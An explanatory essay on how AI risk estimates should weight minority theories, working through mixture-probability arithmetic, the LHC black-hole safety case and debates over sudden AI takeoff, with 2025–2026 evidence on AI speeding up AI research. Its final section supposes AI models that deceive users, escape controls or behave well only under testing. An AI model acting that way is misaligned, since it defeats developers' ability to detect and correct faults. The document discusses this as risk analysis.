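# How Much Weight AI Risk Analysis Should Give to Minority Scientific Theories

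## How a minority theory changes a risk estimate

Analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) risk estimate how likely AI is to cause severe harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their estimates depend on scientific assumptions about how fast AI can improve, whether a computer can do everything a human mind does, and what makes a mind conscious. A *minority theory* is a scientific theory that most relevant experts reject or doubt but some qualified people defend. Three such theories are relevant to AI: that its capability will jump suddenly, that no computer program could reproduce human thought, and that consciousness depends on quantum physics. Each would sharply change some estimate of AI risk if it were true, so analysts have to decide how much weight to give a theory that is probably false.

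A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a theory has a one in twenty chance of being true has a credence of 5% in it. The *conditional risk* under a theory is the probability of the harm if the theory is true. *Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about which theory or model is right, as opposed to uncertainty about the quantities inside a model, such as the growth rate when everyone agrees that growth is exponential.

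The law of total probability ties these together. If exactly one of the theories $T_1, T_2, \dots$ is true, the probability of a harm $X$ is

$$P(X) = \sum_i P(T_i)\,P(X \mid T_i),$$

that is, each theory's credence times its conditional risk, added up. Sums of this kind are already common in writing on AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds the probability of an AI catastrophe from the chances that transformative AI arrives ($p_1$), that it takes over ($p_2$), that it is misaligned ($p_3$), and that an aligned system nevertheless resists correction ($p_4$). The total is $p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$. A minority theory enters by changing one of the factors. A limit on what computers can do would lower $p_1$, and a sudden jump in capability would probably raise $p_2$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which splits the risk differently, into outcomes with and without a prior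 catastrophe, adds a rule of bookkeeping: an analyst may drop a branch only by assuming explicitly that its probability is zero. Someone who leaves a minority theory out of the sum has made that assumption, usually without stating it.

Suppose the consensus view puts the probability of a harm at 5%, and a minority theory with a credence of 5% puts it at 50%. The combined estimate is $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.50$, or 7.25%, which is 45% higher than the consensus estimate.

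Suppose the consensus risk is one in a million, and a theory with a credence of 1% implies a risk of 10%. The total is $0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \times 0.10$, or about 0.1%. That is a thousand times the consensus figure, and nearly all of it comes from a theory the analyst thinks is 99% likely to be false. The consensus figure barely affects the total, which would still be about 0.1% if the consensus risk were one in a billion.

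A minority theory can also lower the risk estimate. If the consensus risk is 10% and a theory with a credence of 5% implies no risk, the total is $0.95 \times 0.10$, or 9.5%.

In general, if $r$ is the consensus risk, $c$ is the credence in the minority theory and $s$ is the risk if that theory is true, the total risk is $r + c(s - r)$. When $s$ is zero, the total is $r(1-c)$, so a theory with 5% credence can lower the estimate by at most 5% of its value. When $s$ is large, the total is at least $cs$ however small $r$ is, so the theory can multiply the estimate by any factor. Neither kind of theory can move the estimate by more than $c$ in percentage points, but the ratio of the new estimate to the old one is what matters when the consensus risk is tiny and the harm enormous.

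The asymmetry reverses when the estimated risk is close to 100%. If a pessimist who puts the risk at 99.9% gives 5% credence to a theory that removes it, the risk falls only to about 94.9%, but the chance of safety rises about fiftyfold, from 0.1% to about 5.1%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the minority theory. When the consensus risk is in the middle of the scale, at 20% or 50%, giving a minority theory a few percent credence changes the estimate little in either direction.

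Where AI falls on this scale depends on who is estimating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe and that each published figure reflects one person's judgement of timelines, technical difficulty and governance. An analyst should expect a minority theory to transform an estimate that starts at one in a million, but not one that starts at 10%.

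In the formula, the consensus risk must be the risk *if the minority theory is false*. An expert who says "5%" may already have allowed for the chance of a sudden jump, in which case adding the jump again would count it twice. The theories in the sum must also be mutually exclusive, but real ones often aren't. For example, a person can believe both that thought is non-computable (no program can carry it out) and that consciousness is a quantum process. When theories can both be true, the analyst needs a separate term for each combination.

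Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a credence. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the theory is true, divided by how probable it is if the theory is false. Multiplying the odds on the theory by this ratio gives the new odds. A credence of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A finding four times as probable if the theory is true changes the odds to 4 to 19, a credence of 17%, and raises the risk estimate in the example above from 7.25% to 12.8%. A finding four times as probable if the theory is *false* would instead lower the 5% credence to 1.3% and the risk estimate to 5.6%. In most sciences the starting credence eventually hardly matters, because evidence keeps arriving. It matters a great deal for catastrophes that have never happened, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*.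 Two of the 67 published estimates of existential hazards they surveyed, both of the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, came from the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

The best-known version of the formula has only two terms. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after a careful report has put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer was that the report gives the probability of the catastrophe *provided that its argument is sound*. With $A$ for "the argument is sound",

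$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the catastrophe has only one chance in a thousand of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. This estimate covers every way the argument could fail, including theories that nobody has thought of yet. A minority theory is one of those ways, and because it has already been identified, someone can work out what it implies.

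Risk analysts usually divide their uncertainty between models and parameters. Ord and colleagues found this too crude because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the background theory. They instead said that an argument is sound if its theory is adequate ($T$), the model derived from the theory is adequate ($M$), and the calculation is correct ($C$). If calculation errors are independent of the other two, the probability that the argument is sound is $P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because physicists of the time did not know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but a poor model, which left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A calculation error destroyed a Mars probe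 in 1999, when imperial and metric units were mixed up. Minority theories belong under $T$, and error rates are harder to find for theories than for models or calculations.

Retraction rates give a rough idea of how often papers are seriously flawed. A study of a medical database found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000, and used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal drew as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only when a flaw is both important and noticed, though they add that physics papers may be more reliable than medical ones. The figure is a weak guide to any single argument, but it shows that an ordinary paper can't justify an estimate as low as one in a billion.

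An undiscovered flaw could in general have made the estimate too high or too low, but when the report's figure is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, and practically any value of $P(X \mid \neg A)$ will be larger. The blogger Scott Alexander, in the 2010 essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, argues more generally that distrust of an argument should move a person back towards whatever they believed before hearing it. If a model gives an election candidate a 99.9999999% chance of winning, a reader who accepts it has moved a long way from 50%, and any doubt about the model should move them part of the way back. Doubt does not have this effect for a ticket in a fair lottery with a billion players, because one in a billion was the starting point and a flaw in one's picture of the lottery favours no ticket over another. The size of the correction therefore depends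 on the starting credence as much as on the error rate, and people disagree widely about where to start for a planetary catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues took up three more objections. One is that the second term can never be eliminated, since any argument may have a flaw. That is true, but adding an independent argument shrinks the term, because both arguments would then have to fail. Another is that the reasoning prohibits everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil destroys the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so and the two risks cancel. Their case depends heavily on this reply, which also shows how a minority theory differs from a bare possibility, since the theory supplies a mechanism that makes disaster more likely under one choice than the other. The last objection applies their argument to itself.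 Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's figure. The estimate is then $0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6}$, about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

None of this matters much for moderate risks. The correction might turn 10% into 10.001%, and no one would act differently.

### The Large Hadron Collider

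Ord and colleagues tested their method on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to switch on. The case is unusually useful here because the danger depended on a minority theory, and the physicists changed their safety argument when that theory gained a respectable defender.

Under the standard theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes. But around 2001, several theorists calculated that if space has extra dimensions of the right kind, gravity becomes strong at very short distances and the LHC might produce a microscopic black hole every second. In 2003, a panel appointed by CERN answered that any such black hole would vanish at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes emit radiation and lose mass, and that small ones do so fastest. A black hole of the kind the LHC might make is expected to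 last around $10^{-27}$ seconds. No one has observed this radiation, but nearly all physicists believe it exists.

The lawyer Eric Johnson recounts what happened next in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history. In 2003 the mathematician Adam Helfer argued that Hawking's derivation rested on dubious assumptions and that physicists should take non-radiating black holes seriously, but few did. A year later, Unruh and Schützhold's *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect* presented counter-examples that deviated strongly from Hawking's result and "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial". It concluded that whether real black holes radiate "remains an open question". William Unruh had helped to establish the orthodox view, so the paper was hard to dismiss, even though he told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. *Black holes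 reconsidered* (2011) grants that black holes may well radiate but still calls it unwise to assume that they must.

CERN also had an argument from cosmic rays. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The Sun has taken about a billion programmes' worth, and both still exist. But the argument has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, so whatever it makes moves fast and may pass straight through the planet. The LHC collides two beams head-on, so its products may be slow enough for the Earth to capture.

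To close the gap, Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking radiation does not occur. Most black holes from particle collisions would start with an electric charge. A charged black hole loses energy to the matter around it and stops inside the Earth or the Sun even at cosmic-ray speed, so their survival shows that charged, stable black holes are harmless. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge. It would do so through the Schwinger mechanism, which rests on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking radiation, and no one has a consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge this way but do not emit Hawking radiation.

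Giddings and Mangano then assumed that oddity too, and turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. The danger depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, higher-dimensional form to the ordinary one. If this crossover lies below about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would need longer than the remaining life of the Sun to grow to a dangerous size. If it lies above about 15 ångströms, black holes from cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs long before they reached their known ages of a billion years or more. In the most extreme case, with five dimensions of space and time, no white dwarf of about the Sun's mass could have lasted more than a few thousand years. The two ranges overlap, so together they rule out danger at every crossover distance. At each uncertain step,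 Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety, with the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

The 2003 and 2008 arguments lower different factors in the mixture formula. The 2003 panel relied on a low credence in stable black holes, and a respected physicist's doubt was enough to weaken that argument. Giddings and Mangano lowered the conditional risk, so giving the minority theory 1% or 10% makes little difference to the total as long as the astrophysics holds. This puts the safety case in a much better position, since experts can argue about a credence for decades. In its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, an independent opinion requested by the president of CERN's Council, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee valued the work for the same reason: observations had replaced plausible but untested theory.

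Johnson reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of risk probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No one can hold a number that low as an overall credence. According to Alexander, a person who is 99% sure that an argument is sound can let it reduce their estimate by a factor of a hundred at most.

Ord and colleagues praised the layered structure of the new case but were not satisfied. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake the product $P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$ has to stay below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error must be under 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume so without a further argument. They could point to an earlier safety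 report, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which had used the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that no one would be around to notice the opposite outcome. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below $10^{-12}$ a year, so the flaw that experts had missed had not been hiding a danger.

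We can roughly estimate the missing number from the layers. If we assign a 1% chance to Hawking radiation failing, 10% to black holes losing their charge anyway, 1% to an error in the dense-star argument, and 10% to the LHC being able to make black holes at all, the product is one in a million. That is 6,500 expected deaths, which is over the limit. If each 1% is instead 0.1%, the product is one in a hundred million, or 65 expected deaths, which is well under the limit. These inputs are invented, and no one can measure them to within a factor of ten. Ord and colleagues were right that the physicists had not shown the risk to be acceptable by this standard, but this arithmetic does not show it to be unacceptable either.

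Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, described black holes that radiate, but slowly, and that would give off harmful radiation as they swallowed matter. By his account, the white-dwarf test does not rule them out. Plaga found no technical mistake in Giddings and Mangano's conclusions and disputed only their starting assumptions, which makes this a case of model uncertainty. The two physicists replied the same month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). CERN's reviewers acknowledged that the white-dwarf result covers the LHC but would need more work for much more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, took up that work for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC.

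### Three meanings of weight

Giving a theory "weight" can mean giving it a share of the risk estimate, giving it a share of research effort, or treating it as a reason for precaution. People who argue about minority theories often shift between these meanings.

A theory's share of the risk estimate can be very different from its credence. In the first example, a theory with a credence of 5% accounted for about a third of the total risk. In the example that started from a risk of one in a million, a theory with a credence of 1% accounted for 99.9% of the total.

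Research effort depends on other considerations. Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on a scenario that, by their own account, most physicists consider "exceedingly improbable, if not impossible". They could defend the time because the stakes were high and the work could settle the question. Governments likewise pay for surveys of large asteroids, though experts put the annual chance of an impact at about one in a billion. Effort also depends, for better or worse, on the standing of the dissenters. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that black holes from the LHC might destroy the Earth in a little over five years. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN never answered him formally, but arranged for two outside physicists to write informal comments and posted them on a website about its environmental record. Unruh's doubt, which he had not connected with the LHC, did far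 more to prompt the new safety case.

A claim on precaution is a claim that someone should act differently before the question is settled. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho made one when they asked a court in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. CERN researched the minority theory but did not delay the machine for it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends a more generous rule, that the larger the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to take a warning seriously. Price concedes that the probabilities will often be imprecise and contested, but replies that decision-makers have nothing better to work with, since doing nothing is also a choice. The rule's weakness is that a large enough imagined harm would justify almost anything. Price's answer for AI is that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That answer does not apply to a minority theory with a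 very small credence, so decision-makers need a separate rule for such theories.

Trade law has had to address when governments may act on minority scientific views. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization ruled on the European Union's ban on hormone-treated beef. According to a University of Reading summary, the judges rejected the idea that a risk assessment must reach a single conclusion matching mainstream science, and held that responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent view from qualified and respected scientists. The European Union still lost on this point because the studies it relied on did not specifically examine residues in the meat of treated cattle.

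## A sudden jump in AI capability

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI about as capable as humans to AI far more capable. People who warn of a sudden takeoff often conflate three claims. The first is that progress will be fast. The second is that it will be self-reinforcing, because AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. The third and boldest is that it will be discontinuous, meaning that capability will jump at once by an amount that would have taken many years at the earlier rate.

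Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year. If it rises by 10 points this year, 15 the next and 23 the year after because each generation of AI speeds up work on its successor, there is feedback. If it starts rising by 30 points a year and stays at that pace because companies are spending more, progress is fast but there is no feedback. If one new system scores 100 points above everything before it, that is a discontinuity, which could come from a single lucky insight without feedback. Feedback changes the slope of the trend, while a discontinuity shifts its level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allows for both kinds of change when it tests whether capabilities sped up with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

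### The arguments for and against a jump

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a sudden jump in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop would be. If each improvement is smaller than the last, or much harder to find, the process slows down.

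Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the loop would be strong, drawing on human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and evolution had little time to redesign them, yet only humans developed science. If a modest biological change could have such a large effect, a modest change to an AI system might too. Yudkowsky also pointed to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer was much like the one before, and the reaction kept dying out until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one other. After that, the reaction grew by itself, doubling about every two minutes. AI that depends on humans for most of its improvements may show just as little sign of runaway growth until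 it passes a similar point.

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008. Hanson objected that a jump of this kind would require one project to improve faster than the rest of the world combined. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small advances by many people, who sell, copy and leak them, and that no single insight supplies the huge stock of skills and knowledge that a generally capable machine needs. He still thought that growth could speed up sharply across the world economy as a whole. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era, and another change of that size could bring doublings within weeks or months.

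Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, similarly argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will build one that is decent at it. People will use the decent one because it is already valuable, so progress will have sped up before the superb one arrives. By his test, a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano also responded to the argument from evolution, noting that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science and technology, so a slight change in what it selected for could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies constantly work to improve useful abilities directly, so few such gains should remain.

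Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI that can do most, but not all, of AI research is useful. Yudkowsky's case for a jump is strongest if such AI is of little use until it can do the whole job, like a bridge that spans 90% of a river. But an assistant who can do 90% of a research project saves a great deal of work, and AI has looked more like that so far, since companies have been using imperfect AI in their own research for years.

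### How strong would the feedback be?

A simple model makes Good's loop precise. Let $S$ be software capability, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do. Let $a$ be the return to research effort, so that 1% more effort speeds up progress by $a$%. Let $b$ be the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so that each 1% rise in $S$ slows further progress by $b$%. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate of $S$ is

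$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{a-b},$$

where $k$ is a constant. Everything depends on the sign of $a-b$. At zero, the two effects cancel and $S$ doubles at regular intervals. Below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last. Above zero, each takes less time, as in the Chicago reactor once it had passed its critical point.

If $a-b = 0.2$, the growth rate of $S$ rises by a factor of $2^{0.2}$, or 1.15, every time $S$ doubles, so each doubling takes $1/1.15$, or 0.87, times as long as the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series, $1 + 0.87 + 0.87^2 + \dots$, which adds up to $1/(1-0.87)$, or about 7.7. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years.

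This curve is much less dramatic early on than at the end. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take about 5.8 times as long as the first, or 35 months in this example, compared with 60 months at a constant rate. The tenth doubling takes between seven and eight weeks, but anyone keeping records would have watched the intervals shrink from 26 weeks to 23, then to 20, and so on. The model therefore describes acceleration rather than a discontinuity, because $S$ passes through every intermediate value and each doubling is only 13% quicker than the last.

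No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail somewhere. The most obvious limit is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a better program does not create more chips to test them on. Suppose $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, but research needs AI labour and computing power in equal measure, and the supply of chips stays fixed. Labour then contributes only half of the return, so $a$ falls to 0.6 and $a-b$ becomes $-0.4$. Each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the last, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

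Slow experiments are another limit. If half of research time is spent waiting for training runs to finish and AI makes the other half ten times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. A given computer can also presumably do only a limited amount of useful work, however good its software.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has tried to quantify the loop using the ratio $a/b$. Progress accelerates when that ratio is above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their central estimate, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, progress would soon slow down, while at the high end the explosion would be much steeper than the example above. They estimated that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that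 it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements based on uncertain inputs, but they show why acceleration and a jump can be hard to tell apart in practice. A government that reviews AI policy once a year would experience ten years of progress in one year as a jump, even if progress was smooth from week to week.

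### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, looked for a base rate of sudden jumps in past technologies. For each measure of performance, such as the length of the longest suspension bridge, the researchers listed the successive records and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. They counted a jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than a hundred years as a large discontinuity.

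In 2020 the group reported ten events that, on reasonably solid data, had produced large jumps, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Large jumps do happen, then, but it is much harder to tell from this list how often. The group looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and invited suggestions, so jumps are bound to be more common in its sample than in technology as a whole.

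Whether progress looks like a sudden jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons represented thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, an AI system's benchmark score might jump without a jump in its ability to run a company or seize power, or the reverse.

Several of the ten came about because someone decided to build a much bigger ship or bridge than anyone had wanted before. These cases are a poor match for AI, because several well-funded AI companies compete on the same abilities and release new models every few months, which leaves less room for a large untapped gain. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor fit the theory better, since each depended on a newly discovered physical effect. None of the ten technologies was used to do the research that improved it, so the study provides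 little evidence about feedback. It supports a low but not near-zero starting credence in a large AI jump.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

2025 was a good year to look for a jump, because companies greatly increased the scale of their training. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, but in August he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. He relied on the "time horizon" measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run.

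Epoch AI's data are similarly smooth. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. By Epoch AI's list, each new record set by a model without reasoning between May 2024 and February 2025 beat the previous one by 0.6 to 2.7 points. The largest recent step came in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this step equaled roughly four months of progress, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required.

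Evidence of feedback arrived more suddenly. In November 2026 METR published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic, where its staff interviewed researchers and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

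Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used this result to estimate how much AI is speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers. Capability comes from better software and more computing power. If AI doubles overall progress without speeding up the supply of chips, software must be improving at more than twice its old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a range of two to three times. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour gets faster, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or between four and nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress accelerates, so Cotra settled on about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had informally reported about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence,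 because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its assessors found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers, it found only a 1.4-fold acceleration. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at publicly released models could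 see a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That step is the closest thing to a discontinuity in the recent data, but it disappears when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own work a month earlier. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of research while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company credited the model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. Both findings can be true, because faster coding does little to speed up a process in which most of the time is spent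 waiting for something else. They are also compatible with METR's findings if Anthropic has automated more of its research than Google has.

Google's position then became less clear. At the end of November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the recovery of its Gemini models, as DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported. He meant that AI was helping to build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for something very different, an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which the company says has not happened yet. A remark in an interview also carries less weight than a formal assessment, though Google's report may have been out of date within two months.

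*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published in October, describes a more direct test of AI's research ability. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better, achieving 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and this was not fairly described in either write-up. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training still could not fully match its result, so coming up with the right idea was not the only obstacle.

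This is good evidence that AI could not yet carry out a whole research project unaided, but it covers one task and is weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up the humans who direct it. A company can make research several times faster with AI that would fail on its own. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast.

Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's findings. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026), and they later raised that figure to 75%. In April, after strong results in coding, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*,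 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in August.

By November the group had changed its mind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's estimates implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. One of their methods assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still gives a date by the end of 2027. A version of their main model that keeps only trajectories matching METR's estimate gives February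 2027, and extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028.

Most of these methods start from the same few measurements at one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Which of the claims is still a minority view

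Few people who study AI closely now dispute that progress is fast. Within a year, the claim that AI speeds up AI research at a leading company has become mainstream, although Google's report shows that it may not hold everywhere. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People still disagree about whether the speed-up will compound until humans are no longer involved in the research.

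Discontinuous takeoff remains the minority theory. Even the AI Futures Project reaches its short forecasts by extending curves, without assuming a jump. Christiano now expects very rapid progress and, in Mowshowitz's summary, a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. This is consistent with his earlier case against a jump, because he predicted gradual acceleration, which can still lead to very rapid progress.

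Bayes' rule shows how a claim can change status so quickly. Suppose that in August 2026 an analyst gave 10% credence to a theory of strong feedback, and that this theory implied a 20% chance of the speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred in November. The group's own model implied a chance of less than 4%. The likelihood ratio is then at least 5, so the analyst's odds rise from 1:9 to at least 5:9, a credence of about 36% or more. If METR's true figure is nearer 1.3, the update should be much smaller. Credences in this field should be dated, because an analyst who still relied on August's expert consensus in mid-November would have been badly out of date.

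The same evidence gives little support to discontinuity. Christiano's argument predicts a smooth curve that bends upwards, and such a curve is compatible with a later jump but isn't evidence for one. Given the low base rate, the small steps in the data and the possibility of a breakthrough like the nuclear one, a credence of between 2% and 10% in a jump of ten years or more seems reasonable, though this range is a judgement.

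### What a jump would do to the risk estimate

A jump is dangerous mainly because it leaves developers less time to learn from failures. When capability grows gradually, a model that deceives its users or escapes its controls will probably do so first while it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Developers can then study the failure, fix the cause and try again. After a jump, the first serious failure might come from a system that nobody can stop.

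Suppose AI has a 20% chance of developing a fault that leads to catastrophe unless someone fixes it in time, and each round of warning and repair has a 50% chance of removing the fault. Gradual progress allows four rounds, fast progress with feedback allows two, and a sudden jump allows none. These numbers and the credences in the table are invented for illustration.

| Path | Credence | Rounds of repair | Conditional risk | Contribution to total |
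|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 30% | 4 | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Fast progress with feedback | 60% | 2 | 5% | 3.0% |
| Jump | 10% | 0 | 20% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 5.4% |

The mixture formula gives a risk of about 5.4%. If the analyst ruled out a jump and kept the other two paths in the same proportion, the risk would be 3.75%. A theory with a credence of 10% therefore raises the estimate by more than two fifths and accounts for over a third of the total. At a credence of 2%, it would raise the estimate only to about 4.1%.

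The effect depends on how well repair works. If a fault that escapes one check is likely to escape the next, for example because the AI has learned to behave well under testing, extra rounds add little safety. If repair never works, all three paths carry a 20% risk, and the credence in a jump makes no difference to the overall risk. Someone who is deeply pessimistic about fixing AI has less reason to care about jumps than someone who expects trial and error to succeed.

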